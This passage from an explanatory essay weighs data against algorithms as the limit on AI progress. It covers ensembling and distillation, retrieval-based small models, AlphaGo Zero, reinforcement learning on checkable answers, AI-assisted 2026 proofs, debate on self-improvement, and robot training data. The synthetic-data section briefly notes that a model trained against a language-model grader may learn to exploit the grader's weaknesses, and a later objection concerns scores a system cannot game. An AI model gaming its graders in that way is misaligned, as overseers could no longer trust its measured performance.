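The second improvement was to train several networks on the same text, each with a different random start and text order, and average their predictions. One explanation is that each network learns useful patterns that the others miss. Averaging five networks of 1.4 billion weights each worked as well as training on 3.75 times the data would have. The paper's better-known figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size.

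An average of eight networks takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but distillation avoids most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues used an average of eight networks, each with 300 million weights, to generate new text, then trained one new network of the same size on the original and generated text together. The best single network had a loss of 3.57, the average of eight had 3.32, and the distilled network had 3.36, which keeps 83 percent of the improvement from averaging. Even when only one network generated the text, a new network of the same size trained this way performed better than the original.

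The generated text contained no facts from outside the original 200 million tokens, so ordinary training must have failed to extract much of what a model could learn from those tokens. This is good evidence that present learning algorithms waste data.

The methods helped with mathematics too. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models used together averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2 percent the usual recipe reached with 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from ordinary tuning, since updating the weights after smaller batches of text had already raised a single model's average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

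Poor tuning can also make a new kind of model look better than it is. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in any order, had seemed to learn more from limited text than ordinary models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* first reproduced this result with 257 million weights, getting losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary design. With strong weight decay, the diffusion loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary loss to 3.42, which removed diffusion's advantage. Hiding random words still helped an ordinary model a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

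Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles of two passes through the data and saved a copy of the network after each cycle, so one training run yielded many different copies. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the copy before it. They then used a small set of held-out text to set how much each copy counted in the final average. With 100 million tokens and a network of 1.8 billion weights, the result was as good as ordinary training on 12.9 times as much text.

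### Saving data or spending compute

The 12.9-fold gain took 960 passes over the data. Training needs about 6 operations per weight for each token, so the total was about $10^{21}$ FLOP. Training a network of the same size once on 1.29 billion fresh tokens would take one seventy-fourth of that compute. Using more compute in place of data makes sense when no more text exists, as with a rare language, but otherwise it would be cheaper to collect more text.

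Mandal and colleagues also found a clearer improvement in the learning algorithm. Their method needed only 56 passes over the same text to match the averaged output of eight separately trained networks, which had taken 256 passes in total, so training used much less compute. Stronger weight decay also adds almost no compute in itself, though it helps most in networks far larger than developers would normally use for so little text. Averaging more networks improves data efficiency mainly by using more compute.

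The version that uses the most compute can't be extended to the whole web. It has 18 weights per token, compared with Chinchilla's 0.05. With the same proportions and number of passes, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would require about $1.3\times10^{32}$ FLOP, more than a million times the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026. Developers would have to use smaller networks and fewer passes, and would presumably gain less. If Kim and colleagues' curves hold, their fivefold gain would persist with larger corpora, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Qin and colleagues' results on repetition make the extrapolation doubtful.

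Children may also need less data because they do more computation on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. At that rate, a 12-year-old who has been awake for 57,000 hours would have used about $2\times10^{23}$ operations, or more than $2\times10^{15}$ for every word heard. Even with 960 passes, the network of Mandal and colleagues used only about $10^{13}$ per token. The comparison is very rough, because most of the brain's work goes into tasks such as seeing and moving. But some of the child's advantage could come from this extra computation, in which case a better algorithm alone wouldn't reproduce it with little compute.

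### A small model that looks things up

Developers could also reduce the need for stored knowledge by leaving most facts outside the model. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, calls such a model a "cognitive core". In a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes it as a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability." It would reason well, recognize when it lacked a fact, and look it up. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that a phone could run such a model all the time for almost nothing.

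Storage experiments suggest how much a small model could still know. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. In 2025, Jack Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per weight using random strings, which have no patterns to learn. At 2 bits per weight, a billion weights could hold Cyc's 30 million assertions at about 67 bits each. A core with a few billion weights could therefore keep a lot of common sense and leave out mainly obscure facts.

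Search can make up for missing facts when the question makes clear what to look for. Meta's Atlas, a 2022 system with 11 billion weights, answered 42 percent of the questions in a standard set after training on 64 examples, 3 percentage points better than a model with 540 billion weights and no search. Jan-nano, a 2025 model with 4 billion weights, scored 83 percent with search on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o without search.

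Finding the answer is much harder when the clues are indirect. On BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI made in 2025 from facts that are hard to find but easy to check, GPT-4o scored 0.6 percent without web access and 1.9 percent with it. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9 percent without web access, and a system that OpenAI had trained for long searches scored 51.5 percent. Web access helped little without the ability to plan a search. But these were large models that already stored a great deal of knowledge, so the test doesn't show that a small core could be trained to search that well.

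Goedecke's main doubt is that reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of a disease can't search for it by name, and may overlook the detail in a patient's history that points to it. Burke and Wills would have had to suspect the nardoo before looking up whether it was safe. Understanding what a search turns up also takes knowledge, as in Byrnes's example of the linear algebra textbook.

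Even learning from a text in the prompt seems to require a lot of earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models by putting examples in the prompt, but concluded that models trained on so little data couldn't learn from them reliably. They cite research in which the parts of a network needed for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A core trained on no more words than a child hears might therefore be unable to use the documents it found.

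In a 2024 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He expects models to get larger before they get smaller, because developers will need large models to rewrite that data so that small ones can learn to think from it.

Under this plan, a successful core would show that the finished system can work without storing most of the facts. Li's results make that plausible, since newer models are much more skilled than older ones of the same size but store hardly any more facts. A successful core wouldn't show that a system can learn to reason from little data, because a large model would still have to learn from the web first. The core could also use a new document as soon as it was published, without retraining, but someone would still have to write it.

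## Whether AI systems can produce their own knowledge

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It started with only the rules and within days played better than a program that had beaten one of the world's best players.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero skipped the first stage and started from a network with random weights. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

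Before each move, a search program explores 1,600 continuations. It favors moves that the network rates highly and moves that have led to good positions so far. The share of visits that each move receives becomes an improved probability, $\pi_a$, which the program uses to choose its move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, giving a result $z$ of 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

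$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small term that restrains overfitting. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the search visits it 800 times out of 1,600 because it keeps turning out well. Training pushes the network's figure toward 50 percent. The next search starts from this better guess and can look for something better still.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master. Master used much the same method but was also given human games and hand-designed features, and it had beaten top professionals 60 to 0.

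Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero therefore didn't need human games, though the comparison doesn't show that they would have harmed it, because the imitating network was never trained further through self-play.

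The network's design mattered a lot too. With the same training games, a newer type of network raised AlphaGo's playing strength by more than 600 points on the Elo scale, and having one network predict both moves and winners added roughly another 600. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97 percent of the time.

In Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, Silver concludes that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume, compared with data and computation. The article notes that AlphaGo Zero had only 4 processors, while its predecessor had 48, but those are the chips it used to play a match. The algorithm replaced human knowledge, but training it took far more compute. Each move in self-play took about 0.4 seconds, so 4.9 million games of 200 moves would have taken one such machine over 12 years. Finishing in three days would take about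 1,500 machines, if each played one game at a time.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky took the result as strong evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Over centuries, people had built up opening patterns and tactics, which experts taught to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better. Yudkowsky wrote that accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains, but a simpler architecture had made it dispensable. He also stressed that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program improving its own design. He admitted that he hadn't predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

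Hanson replied that success at a board game says little about broad competence. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that takes very little compute to run. In a sense, the rules determine the best move in every position, and self-play uses compute to work out what they imply. Self-play could not have taught the program which plants are poisonous. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people also had the rules, yet took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in days. That is a good argument about how fast AI can learn in a domain fully defined by its rules, but it doesn't show how many fields are like Go.

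Christiano attributed the sudden jump to how few people had worked seriously on Go programs. He expected less room for such a jump in valuable AI systems because many companies compete over them. A reader who leaned toward Hanson said they would change their mind if AI showed a long trend of becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Language models have partly met that condition, since the code that defines them has hardly grown. However, their training data have grown enormously, while AlphaGo Zero's human data did not.

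### Learning from answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a language model's answers, much as the final score in Go shows who won. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using such checks, without showing it human-written solutions. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

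The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training program compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive score $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

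In Go, somebody wins even when both players move at random, so a program can learn from its own games without any initial skill. A language model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, however, has only a 0.16 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of 16. It has to be fairly competent before it can learn from its own attempts, and pretraining on human text provides that competence. R1-Zero, despite its name, started from a network trained on trillions of words.

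Researchers disagree about whether the practice then teaches new abilities or only draws out old ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The training seemed to make the model use good approaches more often but lose some rarer ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

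Another 2025 experiment, by Shao and colleagues, added to the evidence that training draws out existing abilities. Rewarding one of Alibaba's Qwen models at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Random rewards didn't work on Llama models, which suggests that the gain depended on behavior Qwen had learned in earlier training.

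Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion with longer training and more varied problems. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it got. It improved most where the original was weakest, so tests on familiar mathematics could easily have missed the gains.

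Yuan and colleagues ran a better-controlled test later in 2025. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, giving each operation a meaningless name, and then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could then apply longer chains too. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-step problems didn't have this effect. The operations were new, so the model can't have found the answers in its pretraining text. For facts, however, *Beyond Reasoning* found only better recall of what models already knew.

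These findings are reasonably consistent. Reinforcement learning can't easily supply a missing fact, but it can make a model better at using and combining the knowledge it already has, which can amount to a new ability. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

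### The Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026, AI systems were proving results that no person had managed to prove. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the Millennium Prize problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Expert forecasters had given AI only a 10 percent chance of solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis.

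Tao had also said in March that such a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The evidence so far suggests that the proof relied on connections. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of its links joined steps in different fields. He compares the method to Deep Blue's search through chess moves, except that this search also had to draw widely on published mathematics.

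Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting, partly from file names. A proof of 17 million lines might also touch more fields just because it is so long. Rubinstein's working guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is better evidence that known mathematics contributed a lot. It lists the published results the argument uses and derives two of the necessary estimates from theorems in the literature. But it takes the main inequality partly from the computer proof, so it doesn't yet show how much of the central idea is new.

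Alpöge's part in the search makes it harder to treat the proof as knowledge an AI produced by itself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage expects that Alpöge's success reflects both skill in steering AI and better models with more compute, but doesn't know how much each mattered.

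Checking allowed mathematicians to accept the result within a day. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the program proves the right theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers used two independent tools to compare the program's statement of the theorem with the standard one, then ran several proof checkers written in different languages. Reading the proof's 17 million lines at ten seconds each, eight hours a day, would take one person 16 years. Rubinstein also checked a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original, so most of the original's length wasn't essential.

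In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) compares the proof to move 37, a surprising move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The comparison is also apt because that version of AlphaGo had learned from human games before it went beyond them, and Claude had similarly learned from human mathematics. No system has yet rediscovered mathematics from the axioms alone, as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered Go from its rules.

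### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a clearer example of AI producing knowledge. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. Better methods had reduced this to about $1.31^n$, but according to the hypothesis, every method needs at least $c^n$ steps for some fixed $c$ above 1. Researchers had relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard.

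On October 26, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic also published one. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The model can't have copied the answer, since the literature mostly assumed the hypothesis was true, but it probably drew heavily on known techniques. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which would have been hard if the ideas had been entirely new to them.

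An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Riemann's conjecture, was also within human reach. Experts had already worked through it when Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). These cases are compatible with Byrnes's view that language models work with concepts people already have, but they also show how much a system can discover within that limit. The necessary material was available and nobody had put it together, so evidently it wasn't a shortage of recorded knowledge that had kept people from these results.

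Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Williams raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

### Synthetic data without a checker

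Synthetic data are training examples that a model or simulator produces. They work well when something can reliably separate good examples from bad ones. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, without any human demonstrations, and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The harder the problem, the more reliable the checker has to be. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a fraction $s$ of right answers and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

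$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 95 percent of the accepted answers are right. If it is right once in a hundred attempts, only 16 percent are, and training on them would mostly teach mistakes. The proof checker Lean accepts practically no wrong proofs, so a model can learn from it even when successes are extremely rare. A second language model that grades essays or business plans is much less reliable, and training may also teach the first model to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

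A model that learns from its own output, with nothing to check that output, tends to lose the rarer parts of what it knew. A simple statistical example is to draw $n$ numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by the standard method, draw $n$ numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Each round multiplies the variance (the squared spread) by $1-1/n$ on average, so with 100 numbers a round, the average variance falls to about 37 percent of the original after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues called the corresponding effect in AI models "model collapse" in 2024. Other researchers found that it largely disappears if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic text to it, which is closer to what they do in practice. But keeping the old data doesn't give the model new information about the world.

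Some of the most valuable knowledge is very slow to check. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, discussed how testing a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. The proof assistant Lean can confirm a proof in hours, but mathematicians learned how useful group theory was only by working with it for generations. Training a model to invent good concepts would need a quicker sign that a concept is good.

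### What companies pay for

AI companies try to make more kinds of work checkable by paying people to build training environments. An environment is a practice version of a task, such as a copy of a shopping website or a spreadsheet exercise, with a way of scoring the result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending, which includes environments, is in the billions of dollars. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for such work, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors over \$1.5 million a day. At its average rate of about \$85 an hour, that buys nearly 18,000 hours of expert work daily.

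Companies spend part of this money on facts and methods, but a good deal of it on judgment. An accountant who writes a scoring guide for a financial model is supplying a standard for judging results, which in Go comes from the rules. The spending therefore suggests that companies can't yet get enough useful feedback from their own systems outside mathematics and code.

Like Millidge, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw it as a sign that human-like learners weren't close, because a good learner could learn skills such as using a web browser or Excel on the job. This inference is reasonable about what the companies lacked at the time, but weaker about what they expected to have a few years later. They needed useful products in the meantime, and practice on many tasks might itself produce a better general learner.

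The amount companies spend on expert data also doesn't show which input is the bottleneck. A sensible company buys more of each input until another dollar spent on any of them would bring the same benefit. Spending billions on expert data shows that more of it helps, but an input that costs little, such as a published idea for a better algorithm, could help more.

### Patel's change of mind

By November 2026, Patel expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His main reason, given in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), was the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad,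 and in 2026 they solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, in 88 hours.

Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that models are best at. Toby Ord had objected that models can prove theorems but show very little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which recipe trains a better model and can find out through persistent trial and error. He adds that researchers had most of the ideas behind the transformer well before 2017, and one of his friends thinks they could have invented it two years earlier. A system good at connecting existing ideas might therefore find the next such design, and accumulated knowledge and search would then have produced the missing algorithm.

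Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define what to measure. In her view, turning vague goals into scores that a system can't game is most of the work of building general AI, and it depends on data and environments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as loss on held-out text or how fast a system learns an unfamiliar video game. He also cites his study with Han to argue that data improve mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields.

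The answer is only partly convincing. His study covered pretraining, and loss misses much of what later training adds, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Later training is the stage where companies pay doctors and accountants to say what good work looks like. Learning speed in new games would be a better target for someone who wanted a general learner, though a system could improve at games without getting better at medicine.

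Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, took a more moderate position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), published a month before Patel's essay. He agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering needed to run experiments on thousands of chips, but he expects this to make research easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature. The disagreement is partly about whether enough experiments would uncover a better kind of learner, which the mathematical results can't settle. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo were closer than one might expect when they debated the question on Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo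 put it above 50 percent.

Other skeptics accept that AI might take over AI research but doubt that expertise in every field would follow quickly. They argue that most jobs take practice to do well, and that for many jobs the relevant data don't exist. A more efficient learner would need less practice, but still some. Patel himself notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. The editor learns partly from how Patel reacts to each cut, and an AI system would have to do the job for a while to get the same feedback.

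## Robotics and other physical work where data are scarce

To learn physical work from examples, a robot needs records of robot movements paired with the sensor readings taken during them, and the internet contains very few. If accumulated knowledge limits AI, robots should lag behind chatbots until somebody collects such records. If the learning algorithm is the limit, a better algorithm should need very few of them.

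Robotics lags behind other areas of AI. In September 2026, when AI systems were close to refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-funded humanoid robots succeeded in only 40 percent of its attempts to tidy unfamiliar living rooms. This lag doesn't show whether data or algorithms are the limit, because a poor learning algorithm with too little data would also lag. The results of adding data or changing the algorithm are more useful evidence.

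### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large model for text and images. Text alone gives a figure of that size. Fifteen trillion tokens, less than half of Qwen3's training set, are about 11 trillion words, and someone who never slept would need

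$$\frac{11\times10^{12}\text{ words}}{240\text{ words a minute}\times525{,}600\text{ minutes a year}}\approx87{,}000\text{ years}$$

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had collected in parallel in under a year. At that rate, matching the language data would take 100,000 years.

The rate of data collection has already risen. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that by November 2025 the start-up Generalist had 270,000 hours (31 years) of recorded manual work and was adding over 10,000 hours a week. Figure, the company behind the living-room test, gathers about 35 minutes of human activity every second, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. At that rate, Figure would collect 2,100 years of recordings per calendar year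 and close the gap in about 48 years. However, its recordings show people, whereas Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's own motor commands.

Hours are also a questionable unit for comparing robot data with text. An hour of reading covers 14,400 words. An hour of controlling a two-armed robot with 14 joints, at 50 commands a second, produces 2.5 million numbers, most of them nearly the same as the ones before. The variety of the data matters too. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, at about seven seconds each. That data made its machines better at sorting and helped them learn to stack, but it wouldn't teach a robot to fold a towel.

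No one has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A four-year-old can pour juice and pull up a zip after about 16,000 waking hours. The robotics company Generalist had over 500,000 hours of data by April 2026, about 30 times as much, but its robots still couldn't do much of what a four-year-old does. This is one of the better arguments that an algorithm is missing. However, the child also has touch, her own experiments and a head start from evolution, as she does when learning to talk.

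Like Sutton, Goldberg expects general methods to work best eventually, given enough data, but doubts that investors will wait that long. As a shortcut, Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data as they go. Waymo's robot taxis already do this.

### From a language model to a robot

Most general robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model that already connects text with images and train it further to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes one such robot model, which the start-up Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It combines a Google model of 4 billion weights with an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million weights that generates the movements.

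The robot's cameras and joint sensors supply recent observations $o$, and a prompt $C$ contains an instruction such as "open the fridge door". The model produces a short sequence of future actions $a$. Training adjusts it to increase

$$\log\pi(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},C_t)$$

which is the log-probability of the actions that the demonstrator took next. A language model's training objective is much the same, with words in place of movements.

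Predicting an average movement would be disastrous. Suppose that a cup is in the way, and half the demonstrators reach around it to the left and half to the right. The average path goes straight through the cup. The action expert therefore starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and learns how to turn it into a plausible movement. During training it sees mixtures

$$x_s=(1-s)\,\epsilon+s\,a$$

with $s$ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict $a-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real movement. When the robot runs, the network follows these directions in small steps from fresh noise and ends up on one side of the cup or the other.

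Ai and colleagues also labeled training episodes with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model can then learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them, because the prompt specifies high quality when the robot is working. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company considers this training recipe more important than the architecture. These labels, like a filter for web pages, could count as either knowledge or part of the algorithm.

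### Four sources of data

Remote operation produces the data that fit a robot best. A person steers the robot through a task while it records camera images and joint movements. Goldberg compares this to puppeteering. The work is slow, and operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but the exact position of each finger is hard to recover from a flat image. Companies therefore make their own recordings. Generalist uses wearable devices. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company turned to a phone app after finding that vendors couldn't supply data with enough variety or quality.

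To learn from human video, a robot has to work out how a human hand's movements relate to its own gripper. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study by Physical Intelligence, found that human video helped more when the model had already trained on a wider range of tasks, places and robots. Without that training, the network represented human and robot data quite differently, but the representations began to overlap as training became more varied. Physical Intelligence attributes this entirely to the larger and more diverse robot data. The result is close to Lenat's claim that a system learns faster when it already knows more, although here the knowledge wasn't written by hand.

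Simulation works very well for walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the company trained an earlier system's balance controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, with no real-world practice. The simulator varied its physical properties at random, so the controller learned to handle a range of conditions and could then handle the real robot. Hands are much harder to simulate. Goldberg explains that friction depends on microscopic features of a surface, and that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

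Robots can also learn from their own trials through reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence used this method in November 2025 to make a model faster and more successful at real tasks. But a robot can't practice faster than real time. At 30 seconds a trial, one robot would need 4.7 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days, and someone would have to keep resetting its workspace.

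### What additional data buy

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University studied which training data matter most. They used handheld grippers to collect over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and tested the resulting models in more than 15,000 robot trials. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon stopped helping.

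Four people then spent one afternoon collecting data in many different places. Robots trained on that data succeeded about 90 percent of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. If a household involved 10,000 such tasks, the same effort for each would take about 90 person-years, far less than the 2,000 that went into Cyc. Gathering knowledge task by task therefore looks feasible, but the tasks were simple, and a robot that fails one time in ten isn't much help.

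To test whether more data helped across tasks, Generalist pretrained its GEN-0 models on different amounts of its data, then trained each further on 16 sets of tasks. Their error in predicting the next action fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with 1 billion weights stopped improving early, while models with 7 billion kept improving. A laboratory that could train only the small models might have concluded that more data would not help.

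Generalist announced that data no longer limited robotics. It could make this claim because it had spent heavily on collecting data, which supports the view that data had been a limit before. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of data mattered more than volume, though the differences were modest. On dexterous tasks, the worst of eight data mixtures had a prediction error only about 5 percent above the best.

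The next model, GEN-1, appeared in April 2026. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Success rate | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist pretrained GEN-1 only on recordings of people, then used about one hour of robot data for each task. The improvement from the first column to the second shows how much pretraining helped. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to attribute to any one change, because Generalist nearly doubled its data, used more compute, changed the algorithms and added reinforcement learning.

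Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports a robot that learns in a way closer to how humans do. Someone shows the robot a new task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot tries it immediately. It succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten simple tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small updates to the weights, based on five minutes of demonstrations, raised the success rate to 83 percent.

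The algorithm camp has long wanted this kind of sample efficiency, but here it came after eight months of pretraining on a very large collection of recordings. Generalist says it didn't train the model specifically to learn from single demonstrations, although it did change the architecture and algorithms during that time. The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent, and Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If that is right, much of the apparent speed of learning comes from accumulated knowledge.

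eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out that learning from a demonstration in the context window isn't lasting learning, because the weights stay the same. GEN-1.5's window holds 30 seconds. A new employee who forgot each lesson after half a minute would need a lot of supervision, so the results don't yet address the lack of continual learning that worries Patel and Sutskever.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

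Figure ran one of the largest tests outside the laboratory. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent in humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold four towels, or make a bed, with 140 attempts at each task. Figure had trained the model on all three tasks, but not in those homes or with those objects. Any attempt in which a person intervened for safety counted as a failure.

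The robots made the bed in 94 attempts, folded all the towels in 87, and put away every toy in 56. Altogether they succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent. A model with the same task training but no pretraining on human recordings succeeded in about 9 percent. This is strong evidence that pretraining on a wide range of human movement helps robots work in new places.

Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight units of human data, with everything else unchanged. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action, and the errors of the first three models accurately predicted that of the fourth. According to 极客公园, Figure claims to have found a scaling law for transfer from humans to robots. But the law describes prediction error, and the household tests compared only two models, so nobody can yet say how much data would raise the household result from 56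 to 90 percent.

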